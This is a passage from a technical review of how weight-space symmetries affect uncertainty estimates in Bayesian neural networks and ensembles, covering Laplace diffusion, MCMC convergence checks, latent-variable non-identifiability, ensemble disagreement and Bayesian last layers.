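Linearization discards the network's own nonlinear predictions. Roy and colleagues propose Laplace diffusion to keep them. Starting from the trained weights, they take a series of small random steps. Before each step, they recompute J at the current weights, remove the kernel directions, and scale the step to be shorter where the predictions are more sensitive to the weights. Linearized Laplace corresponds to taking one large step instead.

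In the two-weight network, a small step in the weights changes the slope by up to about √37 times the step's length at (1, 6) and √13 times at (2, 3). The scaling cancels these factors, so a small scaled step typically changes the slope by the same amount at both points. The walk therefore moves from one hyperbola to another instead of along any of them.

Roy and colleagues compared the three methods on MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing images) with a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with a network of 270,000 weights. The last column shows how well each method's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

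| Method | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Laplace | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% | 0.60 |
| Linearized Laplace | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 0.85 |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 0.86 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so on the first two datasets the ordinary Laplace approximation had reduced a working classifier to close to chance. It did better on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior there to get meaningful samples. A narrow prior reduces the underfitting, but it also shrinks the uncertainty almost to zero. All three methods used the same prior on each dataset, which makes the comparison controlled, but tuning the prior for each method might have narrowed the gaps.

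Laplace diffusion takes several times as long as standard Laplace sampling. It also needs the full curvature matrix. Most practical Laplace methods keep only the diagonal or a few blocks of that matrix, and this approximation breaks the invariance. In *Bayesian deep learning*, an August 2026 lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Roy's co-author Søren Hauberg said that diffusion takes too much computation to be worth it.

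Hauberg presented an alternative that needs less computation. It draws one Gaussian sample and projects it onto the kernel. A direction belongs to the kernel of the whole dataset only if it belongs to the kernel of every small batch, so the algorithm can project onto one batch's kernel after another until the sample lies in all of them. The projection keeps the directions that diffusion removes. The aim is to keep predictions on the training data unchanged and let them vary elsewhere, where a shortage of data should make us uncertain.

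In Hauberg's results, the method left accuracy on familiar images unchanged and improved the detection of unfamiliar ones, including for an ImageNet classifier with 28 million weights. Hauberg still told the audience that the group doesn't currently recommend its own methods and that the problem is hard.

### Sampling and what counts as convergence

MCMC doesn't assume the posterior is Gaussian, and exploring one copy of the posterior is enough for correct predictions. But it is hard to tell whether a chain has explored that copy thoroughly, because R̂ is usually computed separately for each weight.

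*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to address this problem with a very large amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on modern architectures, using the full training set at every step. The runs used 512 of Google's TPU chips and as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data. To check whether separate HMC chains gave similar results, they computed R̂ for both the predictions and the weights. R̂ was below 1.1, a common threshold, for 91% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. Agreement between chains was weaker for the weights.

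Most of the weights nevertheless had R̂ near 1, which is surprising for chains that should be stuck in different orderings of the hidden units. A contributor to *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, suggested that if the data barely affect a weight, it follows the prior in every chain, so its samples look alike across chains. Kobialka and colleagues later described this effect as prior conformity. Because of it, a good R̂ for individual weights is weak evidence that the chains have explored the same solutions.

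Agreement between chains on ordinary test images can mislead too. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) tests the CIFAR-10 samples from that study on corrupted images. On some corruptions, accuracy differed by up to 8% between chains, far more than within a chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. Reordering the hidden units can't cause such differences, so these chains had sampled different functions.

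Sommer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect separate chains to agree, even about predictions. In their experiments, the chains of a well-calibrated network still differed substantially in the functions they represented, and combining more chains turned overconfident prediction intervals into nearly accurate ones. They therefore check each chain separately. They split a chain into four consecutive parts and compute R̂ between the parts. They also track how well the chain's accumulated samples predict held-out data and look for the point where the score levels off.

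Their method, deep ensemble initialized MCMC, also avoids starting chains from random weights. It trains several networks in the ordinary way and then starts one chain from each. With ReLU units, a chain that started from random weights often got stuck immediately and predicted worse than linear regression. The new method needed 100 warm-up steps, compared with 10,000 for the best chains with random starts.

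Drawing 1,000 samples per chain gave a higher average log predictive density than the ensemble of starting networks on all six regression datasets. It rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on the aircraft wing data and from −1.05 to −0.75 on a protein dataset. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the gain from 1.93 to 2.06 was smaller than the standard deviation. However, the method gives every chain equal weight. If the chains never cross between regions, the share of chains in each region depends on where ordinary training ended and may not match the region's posterior probability.

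### When latent inputs absorb the signal

So far, the redundancy itself has been harmless and the approximation has done the damage. A different kind of redundancy appears in networks that take random noise as an extra input. These models predict

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where each observation has its own latent value z, drawn from a Gaussian independently of x. Passing z through the network lets the noise in y change size and shape with x. For example, y could be a patient's response to treatment and z an unmeasured factor such as stress.

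Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that weights and latents can trade explanatory power. Their simplest network has a single unit, which outputs W(x + z) when this is positive and a fixed fraction of it when it is negative. For any non-zero C, the following replacement leaves every training output unchanged:

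W → W/C, z → (C − 1)x + Cz

If W = 6, x = 2 and z = 0.5, the output is 6 × (2 + 0.5) = 15. With C = 0.8, the new weight is 7.5 and the new latent is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the output is still 7.5 × 2 = 15. But for a new input we don't know z and have to draw it from its prior, centered on zero. At x = 10, the true model then predicts 60 on average and the altered one predicts 75. Unlike a permutation or a rotation, this change alters the function we use for prediction.

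The posterior density favors the altered version. Suppose z has variance 1 and the mean square of x is 4. The mean square of the new latents is then

0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8

The altered latents are smaller than the true ones, so they are more probable under their prior. This raises the log-posterior by about 0.1 per observation. Under a standard Gaussian prior, raising W from 6 to 7.5 lowers the log-posterior by about 10, regardless of the number of observations. After roughly 100 observations, the wrong weight has the higher posterior density, and the difference grows with more data. Yacoby and colleagues prove that this happens with probability approaching 1 for any bounded prior on W, as long as the mean square of x exceeds the variance of z. They extend the result to networks with one hidden layer.

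The bias affects the joint peak over the weights and all the latents. In the one-unit network, the data can identify W if we instead average over the latents z, because different values of W then give different distributions of y. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether exact averaging gives the right predictions in general.

Practical methods approximate the joint posterior, though, so they have the same problem. When Yacoby and colleagues used mean-field variational inference, the latents memorized the data and the network fitted the underlying function poorly. Better optimization wouldn't necessarily help. On a dataset with two branches, they tried several starting points, and in four of five random draws the solution with the highest ELBO put probability where there were no data.

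Their remedy, noise-constrained approximate inference, enforces two assumptions that the altered solutions break: that z is independent of x, and that the latents taken together follow their prior. It starts from the weights of an ordinary trained network with every latent centered on zero, so that the weights have to explain the data first. It then adds a penalty for each broken assumption:

loss = −ELBO + λ₁ × (dependence between x and z) + λ₂ × (distance of the latents from their prior)

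The method had a higher average test log-likelihood than standard variational inference on all five synthetic datasets and all six real ones. On a wine-quality dataset, the log-likelihood rose from −1.71 to −0.85. On the building energy data, a plain Bayesian neural network without latent variables had a higher log-likelihood than the new method, but its 95% intervals contained only about 80% of the test points, compared with about 94% for the new method.

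Most of the benefit seems to come from the careful starting point. On four of the five synthetic datasets, using it with both penalties set to zero worked as well as the full method. The penalties helped on the fifth, where the noise was strongly skewed.

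## When does disagreement within an ensemble measure uncertainty?

A deep ensemble doesn't need a Gaussian approximation or a Markov chain. We can measure the disagreement between its networks in either their outputs or their latents. Symmetries can change a network's latents without changing its outputs, so networks with identical outputs can appear to disagree when we compare their latents.

### Latents from separately trained encoders

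Suppose K networks compute the same function, but each has its own rotation Qₖ of the latent space. Network k has the latent zₖ = Qₖz and a head that reverses the rotation. The usual disagreement score is the mean squared distance of the latents from their average z̄:

spread = (1/K) Σ ‖zₖ − z̄‖² = (1/K) Σ ‖zₖ‖² − ‖z̄‖²

Rotations preserve length, so the first term is ‖z‖². The second expands to

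‖z̄‖² = (1/K²) Σⱼ Σₖ zⱼ · zₖ

The K terms with j = k each equal ‖z‖². If the rotations are independent and uniformly random, the other terms average zero. The expected value of ‖z̄‖² is therefore ‖z‖²/K, which gives

expected spread = (1 − 1/K) ‖z‖²

For five networks, the expected score is 0.8‖z‖². In the earlier example, two inputs had latents (3, 1) and (0, 2), with squared lengths of 10 and 4. Their expected scores are 8 and 3.2, so the first input looks 2.5 times as uncertain as the second, although all five networks agree about both. The score measures the length of the latent vector, and more training data would not reduce it to zero.

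With only two networks, the result depends heavily on their rotations. If they are 0 and 180 degrees, the latents of the first input are (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0) and the spread is 10, the largest possible value. If both networks have the same rotation, the spread is zero.

In high dimensions, chance affects the score much less. For five networks with 512-dimensional latents, its standard deviation is about 1.4% of its mean. Many encoders also scale every latent to length 1, and then all inputs get nearly the same score.

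If a ReLU follows the latent and weight decay fixes the scale of the coordinates, the only remaining symmetries are permutations of the coordinates. For K networks, the expected spread is then (1 − 1/K) times the squared distance between z and a vector whose entries all equal the average coordinate of z. That squared distance is 2 for both (3, 1) and (0, 2), so five networks give an expected spread of 1.6. The spread measures how uneven the coordinates are, which is also unrelated to uncertainty.

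The problem is relevant to JEPAs because their predictions are latents. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) lists the variance across independently trained predictors as a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If each training run also learns its own encoder, the predictions have unrelated coordinates, so their variance is mostly an artifact of the mismatch.

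*Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for encoders that serve many tasks. Two encoders can put the same input at almost opposite ends of the latent space even though the best heads for each encoder make identical predictions on every task. As in the derivation above, this result requires that the heads can undo a linear map.

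They also tested latent variance on real image encoders, training ten with each of three self-supervised methods. They then trained linear heads to tell apart every pair of classes in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured an image's reliability in two ways, by how confident the heads' predictions for it were and by how accurate they were. If latent variance measured uncertainty, the images with the lowest variance would be the most reliable. The rank correlation between low variance and reliability ranged from −0.20 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was negative in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-100. Random rotations alone would give correlations near zero, so the encoders probably differed in other ways.

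The same encoders did contain information about reliability. Park and colleagues found an image's 100 nearest neighbors among 5,000 reference images in each encoder, then measured how much the lists overlapped across encoders. The overlap correlated positively with reliability in all 24 comparisons, with values from 0.17 to 0.42. Rotating an encoder's representations doesn't change which images are nearest, so it doesn't affect the overlap. Relative representations, which describe an input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, rely on the same invariance.

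Latent variance can also miss real disagreement. Park and colleagues give the example of a fox image that has the same coordinates in two latent spaces but is among dogs in one and among cats in the other.

### Summaries that symmetry does and doesn't affect

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x shows both kinds of error. Its latent is w₁x. The table compares two ensembles of two networks each at x = 10, with noise variance 1:

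| Summary | Weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) | Weights (2, 3) and (2, 4) | Does symmetry affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive variance | 0 | 100 | No |
| Mutual information between output and weights | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| Trace of the weight covariance | 13 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Distance between the two latents | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Prediction from the averaged weights | 0 | 70 | Yes |

The first two networks agree and the second two don't, but the total variance of the weights (the trace of their covariance) is larger for the first pair. The distance between latents is also larger for the first pair, because the second two networks differ only in their heads and so have the same latents.

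Mutual information measures how much an observed output would tell us about the weights. If f is the function that the weights w compute, then

I(y; w) = I(y; f) + I(y; w | f) = I(y; f)

The term I(y; w | f) is zero because, once we know the function, the weights give no further information about the output. Moving probability along an orbit therefore can't change the mutual information. It can't change the predictive variance either, because we compute the variance from the outputs alone.

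Rügamer's proposed measure of epistemic uncertainty includes this trace. Including it is reasonable for procedures that use the weights directly, such as the continual-learning method described earlier, but misleading for someone who wants to know how far to trust a prediction. Rügamer agrees that working in function space largely avoids this problem.

### What disagreement between outputs measures

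Disagreement that remains after removing the effect of symmetry isn't necessarily epistemic uncertainty. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random-feature models, which are networks with fixed random hidden weights and trained output weights. Each model has more hidden units than training points and fits the data exactly with the smallest possible output weights.

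The average of infinitely many such models provably makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance of predictions within the ensemble is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much we should expect a prediction to change if we made the network wider.

This can coincide with a Bayesian answer. If the hidden units' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, then for N training points and D hidden units,

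ensemble variance = C × v(x) / (D − N − 1)

Here v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts its prior directly on functions, and C is the same for every input. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty in the same order as the Gaussian process does. But the ensemble's variance still depends on the width of the networks. With the same six training points, going from 200 to 400 hidden units roughly halves it.

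With ReLU units, even the ranking can change. In a simulation with six training points and 200 ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and the Gaussian process variance differed substantially across the input range. The theory covers models with little or no regularization in which only the output weights are trained, so it applies less directly to ordinary deep ensembles. But in experiments on housing data, ensembles of fully trained networks also performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

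### Several predictors on one encoder

Some working systems do measure disagreement in latent space. They avoid the rotation problem by giving every member the same encoder.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in Plan2Explore, an agent that explores simulated environments without a task reward. One encoder turns each camera image into an embedding h of 1,024 numbers. Five small networks each predict the next image's embedding from the agent's current state s and a proposed action a. The agent then looks for actions for which the five predictions differ most.

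All five networks are trained to predict the same target. Rotating the encoder's embeddings rotates the target, and after retraining, all five predictions rotate with it, so the distances between predictions stay the same. If one network rotated its predictions differently, its prediction error would be large, and training would correct it.

Sekar and colleagues justify the score as an approximation to information gain, the amount that the next embedding is expected to reveal about the true weights w of the predictor:

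I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next embedding, and the second is the part that would remain even if we knew the weights. Three assumptions turn this into a variance:

1. The posterior over weights consists of the five trained networks, each with probability 1/5.
2. Each network's prediction μₖ is the center of a Gaussian with a fixed variance. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so the second term is constant and we can ignore it.
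3. The first term is the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians, which has no closed form. It is largest when the centers are far apart, so the variance of the centers can stand in for it.

The resulting score is

disagreement = (1/(K − 1)) Σ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖²

The third assumption is the loosest. Learning which of five equally likely networks is right can give at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, but the variance of their predictions has no upper limit. With two networks and noise variance 1, predictions that are 10 apart give almost the full 1 bit. Predictions that are 100 apart give almost no more information, but their variance is 100 times larger.

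The variance also depends on the scale of the embedding. Doubling every embedding and every prediction quadruples the variance, while the information gain stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. The variance can therefore rank actions under one encoder, but its absolute value means little. In Plan2Explore the scale can drift because the encoder keeps learning during exploration.

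Disagreement has a big advantage over prediction error as a reward because it fades when the environment is merely noisy. If the next image is random, the prediction error stays high forever. But networks trained on squared error should all converge to the average next embedding, so their disagreement should fall to zero as data accumulate.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks. The agent first explored without rewards, then used its learned model of the environment to practice each task. Its average score was 564, compared with 489 for exploration driven by prediction error and 342 for random exploration. An agent that received the task's rewards from the start scored 695. Plan2Explore did best among the reward-free methods on 10 of the 20 tasks. So disagreement helped the agent choose what data to collect, although the experiments didn't check whether it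 matched the information gain.

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) don't use an ensemble in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*. Their model predicts a distribution over a latent for the next state, then updates it after observing that state. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated and original distributions. Since both are in the same latent space, rotating or rescaling that space doesn't change the divergence. On a simulated running robot, their agent reached about 73% of the possible regions of the state space, compared with about 60% for an agent driven by ensemble disagreement. The reward measures information about the latent, so it isn't a direct estimate of uncertainty about the weights.

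### Several decoders on one encoder

*Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg, 2024) applies the same idea to variational autoencoders by training one encoder with several decoders. Each training step updates the encoder and one randomly chosen decoder, so all the decoders have to use the same latent coordinates.

When an ensemble of decoders shares a latent space, one can measure uncertainty at a point by decoding it with every decoder, computing the standard deviation of each pixel across the decoders, and averaging over the pixels. In a two-dimensional latent space for three classes of MNIST digits, this uncertainty generally grew with distance from the latents of the training images. The measure would be meaningless for separately trained autoencoders, because one might use a region for sevens where another used it for threes, and their decoders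 would then disagree even where there were plenty of data.

Syrota and colleagues wanted the uncertainty in order to define better distances between latents. Since latent coordinates can bend without affecting the model, they measure a path by how much the decoded image changes along it. They divide the path into short steps and add up the squared changes, a total called the path's energy. The path with the lowest energy between two latents is the geodesic. For one step from z₁ to z₂, averaging over decoders f gives

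E‖f(z₂) − f(z₁)‖² = ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr(Σ₁₁) + tr(Σ₂₂) − 2 tr(Σ₁₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average decoded images at the two ends of a step, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are their covariances across decoders, and Σ₁₂ is the covariance between the decoded images at the two ends. Steps should count as longer where the decoders disagree, which should keep geodesics close to the data.

In practice the geodesics strayed further from the data than the researchers had hoped. They suspected that the decoders were too similar because all of them had trained on the same data, so they dropped the last term by decoding the two ends of each step with independently chosen decoders. This raises the energy of paths through uncertain regions, but the energy now mixes distance with uncertainty, so even a path that stays at one point has positive energy.

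They then retrained the models with 30 random seeds and measured the geodesic distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. The ensemble's distances varied clearly less than those from an earlier method, in which a single decoder's noise variance increases away from the data. This held on MNIST and FashionMNIST with two-dimensional latents and, by a smaller margin, on MNIST with 50-dimensional ones, with t-statistics from −6.5 to −16.8. The paper's p-values are close to 1 only because it states its null hypothesis the wrong way round. Stable distances are useful, but they don't show that the decoders' uncertainty is the right size.

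### What a shared encoder leaves out

A shared encoder removes the random rotations, but also any real disagreement between encoders. For any output, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance for a given encoder + variance between encoders' average outputs

An ensemble with one encoder estimates only the first part, and only for that encoder.

Suppose each input has two features, which are always equal in the training data, and the target is their sum. One encoder could keep only the first feature and another only the second. In both cases, a head that doubles the latent fits the training data perfectly. For a new input (1, 3), the correct output is 4, but the first network predicts 2 and the second predicts 6, so the variance of their predictions is 4. If we instead train a hundred heads on the first encoder, all of them can wrongly predict 2, and the variance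 is then zero.

Syrota and colleagues have good reason to leave the encoder out. A variational autoencoder's model consists of the prior on the latents and the decoder. These two determine the distribution of an image's latent by Bayes' rule, and the encoder is only a fast way to approximate that distribution. So, in principle, the only uncertainty about the model's weights is uncertainty about the decoder.

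This argument doesn't carry over to predictors like those in Plan2Explore, where the encoder determines what counts as an outcome. If the encoder discards some feature of the next image, the predictors can't disagree about it. Disagreement has also been tested in world models with shared encoders. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that it can stop tracking error away from the training data, and *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) found that it can even fall when a slippery floor more than doubles the error.

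We can include uncertainty about the encoder by training several complete networks and comparing their outputs. This takes a full training run for each member and requires a task that defines the outputs. A self-supervised encoder often has no such task yet, so we can compare only latents.

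## What does fixing part of the model achieve, and what does it cost?

Predictors that share an encoder have comparable outputs because they all use the same axes. More generally, if we hold enough of a redundant model's parameters constant, no symmetry can act on the rest.

If we fix w₁ at 2 in the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, the network computes 6x only when w₂ is 3. Any non-zero constant would remove the symmetry and make w₂ identifiable, but the size of the constant also affects the prior on functions. Under a standard Gaussian prior on w₂, the slope has a prior standard deviation of 2 if w₁ is 2, but only 0.01 if w₁ is 0.01. In the second case, a slope of 6 needs a w₂ of 600, which is extremely unlikely under the prior.

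### Zeros in the loading matrix

Factor analysis with q factors has q(q − 1)/2 free rotation parameters. A popular constraint, which Anderson and Rubin suggested in 1956, sets that many loadings to zero. The first measurement can load only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. The top q rows of the loading matrix L then form a lower-triangular matrix T.

Suppose T is invertible and a rotation Q turns it into another lower-triangular matrix, TQ. Then Q = T⁻¹(TQ) is a product of lower-triangular matrices, so it is lower-triangular. A lower-triangular orthogonal matrix must be diagonal, with diagonal entries of 1 or −1. This leaves 2^q sign patterns, and requiring positive loadings on the diagonal leaves one.

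The resulting axes depend on the order of the measurements. In the earlier example, verbal tests had loadings of (1, 0) and mathematical tests had loadings of (0, 1). Suppose we add a test of word problems with loadings (0.6, 0.8) and list it first, followed by a mathematical test. The constraint forces the word-problem loadings to be (1, 0), which changes the mathematical loadings to (0.8, 0.6) and the verbal loadings to (0.6, −0.8). The covariances between tests stay the same, but the first factor is now whatever the word-problem test measures.

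The constraint can also fail if the first measurement reflects none of the factors, because its loadings are then all zero and stay zero under any rotation. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras point out that the loadings are no longer identifiable in this case, so the choice of the first q measurements is crucial.

The order of the measurements can even affect predictions, through the prior. Suppose there are five factors and each free loading has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1. The covariance between the first two measurements is a single product of loadings, with prior variance 1, while the covariance between the fifth and sixth is a sum of five such products, with prior variance 5. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras mention this kind of order dependence as a drawback of such constraints, and their own method leaves the loadings unconstrained.

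### Untrained weights inside a network

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, apply the same principle to neural networks. In their "W-Asymmetric" networks, each layer uses the weight matrix

W′ = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F

Here ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, W contains the trainable weights, F contains random constants, and M is a matrix of ones and zeros that determines whether each entry comes from W or F. Every hidden unit has a different pattern of ones and zeros. If one unit has constants on inputs 2 and 5 and another has them on inputs 3 and 5, swapping the units would require changing some of those constants, which stay fixed during training.

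Lim and colleagues prove that if the constants are all zero, no reordering of the hidden units preserves the network's connections. The inputs can't move, and each first-layer unit connects to a different set of inputs, so no first-layer unit can move either. The same argument then applies to each later layer.

With constants of zero, however, we can still rescale a ReLU unit, because multiplying zero by c leaves it at zero. A non-zero constant blocks this. The experiments use non-zero constants, which Lim and colleagues believe remove the rescaling symmetry, though they haven't proved it. They also found that the constants had to be large, for example with a standard deviation of 1 when the trained weights start at about 0.03. This is probably because swapping two units would barely change the function if the constants were small.

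Large constants still leave some redundancy. Lim and colleagues show that a wide enough four-layer asymmetric network can reproduce any two-layer standard network. It can therefore reproduce every reordering of that network's units, using different weights each time.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks tests how much symmetry remains in practice. For standard wide ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the averaged network's loss was 2.64 higher than the mean loss of the original two. For asymmetric versions, it was only 0.03 higher. The trained weights still had not converged to the same values. In a similar experiment with graph neural networks, the loss increase fell from 1.45 to 0.07, but the average distance between two networks' weights fell by only about 9%.

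Lim and colleagues also trained Bayesian versions by variational inference, using a Gaussian that allows some correlation between weights. The table gives averages over ten runs. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, asymmetric | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, asymmetric |
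|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 57.1% | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 16 fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 55.2% | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 77.4% | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-20 with batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 58.4% | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| ResNet-20 with layer normalization, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 0.090 | 0.086 |

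The standard 16-layer network failed to train. Its test loss of 2.28 is close to ln 10 (2.30), the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. Its calibration error is low because its confidence is about as low as its accuracy. The other gains in accuracy were at most 1.7 percentage points, and calibration hardly changed.

The asymmetric networks usually had fewer trainable weights, but this doesn't explain the gains. On CIFAR-100, an asymmetric ResNet-20 reached 49.3% accuracy after 25 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 46.8% for the standard network and 46.5% for a standard network narrowed to have as many trainable weights as the asymmetric one. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the large constants may change training in ways unrelated to symmetry.

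Strong asymmetry also slows ordinary training. Standard ResNets took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. Fixing only the biases so that the hidden units have a set order is gentler, but it didn't remove the symmetry effectively.

### Freezing the encoder

A more common approach is to train an encoder, freeze it, and put a posterior only on the linear head. This is called a Bayesian last layer. The latent φ(x) is then a known list of d numbers for each input, and the model is an ordinary linear regression:

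y = φ(x)ᵀw + ε

The noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ², and each entry of the head w has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the latents of the training inputs, and let Y be the vector of training outputs. Up to a constant, minus the log-posterior is

‖Y − Φw‖²/(2σ²) + λ‖w‖²/2

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. The inverse of its covariance is the matrix of second derivatives, λI + ΦᵀΦ/σ². The epistemic variance of the prediction for a new input is therefore

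v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (λI + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ φ(x)

and adding σ² gives the total predictive variance.

With the encoder frozen, the posterior is proper and has a single peak for any positive λ. A flat prior on the head (λ = 0) also gives a proper posterior if the training latents span the latent space, whereas a flat prior on the encoder and head together does not.

What if we had frozen a different version of the same encoder, with latents Aφ(x) for some invertible matrix A? Writing G for ΦᵀΦ/σ² and keeping the same prior on the head, we get

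v_A(x) = φᵀAᵀ (λI + AGAᵀ)⁻¹ Aφ

The matrix in parentheses equals A(λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ + G)Aᵀ. When we invert it, the outer factors cancel:

v_A(x) = φᵀ (λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ + G)⁻¹ φ

If A is a rotation, AᵀA is the identity, so A leaves the variance unchanged for every input. Conversely, suppose A leaves the variance unchanged for every possible latent vector φ. Two symmetric matrices S and S′ with φᵀSφ = φᵀS′φ for every φ must be equal, so λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ + G = λI + G. Since λ is positive, AᵀA is the identity and A is a rotation. Every other invertible map therefore changes the variance for some latent vectors.

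The last formula also shows that stretching the latents by A has the same effect as leaving them unchanged and changing the head's prior covariance from I/λ to AᵀA/λ. For example, suppose the encoder gives all 100 training inputs the latent (1, 0), and both λ and σ² are 1. The table shows the epistemic variance for two new inputs whose original latents are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Change to the latents before freezing | Variance for the familiar input, (1, 0) | Variance for the unfamiliar input, (0, 1) |
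|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Rotate by any angle | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Triple the second coordinate | 0.0099 | 9 |
| Divide both coordinates by 10 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |

All four versions can compute the same functions, but the unfamiliar input has about 100 times the variance of the familiar one in the first version and only twice the variance in the last. More data from the same source wouldn't help, because the training latents have no component in the second direction. The frozen scale matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where people most need an uncertainty estimate.

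Dividing every latent by 10 is equivalent to multiplying λ by 100, so tuning λ on data can correct the overall scale but not unequal stretching of different directions. Whitening the latents before fitting the head would correct the unequal stretching, because after whitening, any two invertible linear versions of an encoder differ only by a rotation.

The formula for v(x) contains the training inputs but not the training outputs. Blau, Ott and Ramos (2019), in *Bayesian Curiosity for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to reward a robot for reaching unfamiliar states. They train the encoder on demonstrations and then freeze it, because changing it would invalidate the sums already accumulated in ΦᵀΦ. After each episode, they can update the variance without knowing any outputs. But because v(x) doesn't depend on the outputs, it can't reveal errors on inputs with familiar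 latents.

### When frozen features are good enough

The last-layer formula gives the same variance to any two inputs with the same latent. It can therefore work only if the encoder separates the inputs that the model predicts well from those it predicts badly.

Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, tested this on networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. They compared the last-layer formula with a shallow ensemble, which has one encoder and many linear heads. The whole shallow ensemble trains together to minimize

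½ [Δ²/s² + ln(2πs²)]

for each example, where Δ is the error of the average prediction and s² is the variance between heads. This loss is smallest when s equals the size of the error, so training pushes the encoder to separate easy examples from hard ones.

The researchers scored each method's uncertainty on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the same error everywhere and 100 is knowing the size of every error. They also tried two kinds of fine-tuning, starting from heads sampled from the last-layer posterior:

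| Material | Last-layer formula | Fine-tuning the heads only | Fine-tuning the whole network | Shallow ensemble from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Water | 22.5 | 28.6 | 34.9 | 49.8 |
| Barium titanate | 41.5 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 73.8 |
| Ionic liquid | −77.5 | −137.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Amorphous carbon | −16.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 31.7 |

With a frozen encoder, the last-layer formula was useful for only two of the five materials. The clearest failure was the ionic liquid, whose data include some structures of very low density. The formula assigned these structures low uncertainty, but the model's errors there exceeded 50 meV per atom. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that the encoder had mapped them to nearly the same latents as ordinary structures, so no head could distinguish the two. The fine-tuning results support this, because adjusting only the heads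 made the score worse, while adjusting the encoder as well fixed the problem. But fine-tuning the whole network can also make the score worse, as it did for barium titanate, where the score fell from 41.5 to 5.4.

Schäfer and colleagues also added random noise of equal size in every direction to a trained head. The variance between the resulting heads depends only on the length of the latent vector, as it does with randomly rotated latents. It is proportional to ‖φ(x)‖², which is also what the last-layer formula gives before any data are included. The score was negative for every material.

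Good uncertainty estimates for energies didn't guarantee good ones for forces, which are the derivatives of the energy with respect to the atoms' positions. For the ionic liquid, both methods underestimated the uncertainty of forces on boron and fluorine atoms but not on the others, so scaling all the estimates by the same factor couldn't correct them. Including force errors in the shallow ensemble's training removed this problem. With 32 heads, however, each epoch took roughly 3 to 17 times as long as for a single model, depending on the architecture.

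Training with uncertainty for energies only, then fine-tuning with forces included, cut training time by up to 96%. For an existing model, Schäfer and colleagues recommend sampling heads from the last-layer posterior and then fine-tuning the whole network. The encoder is then no longer frozen, so the posterior is no longer exact. The spread between the heads becomes an error estimate learned from the network's training errors.

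### When the encoder keeps learning

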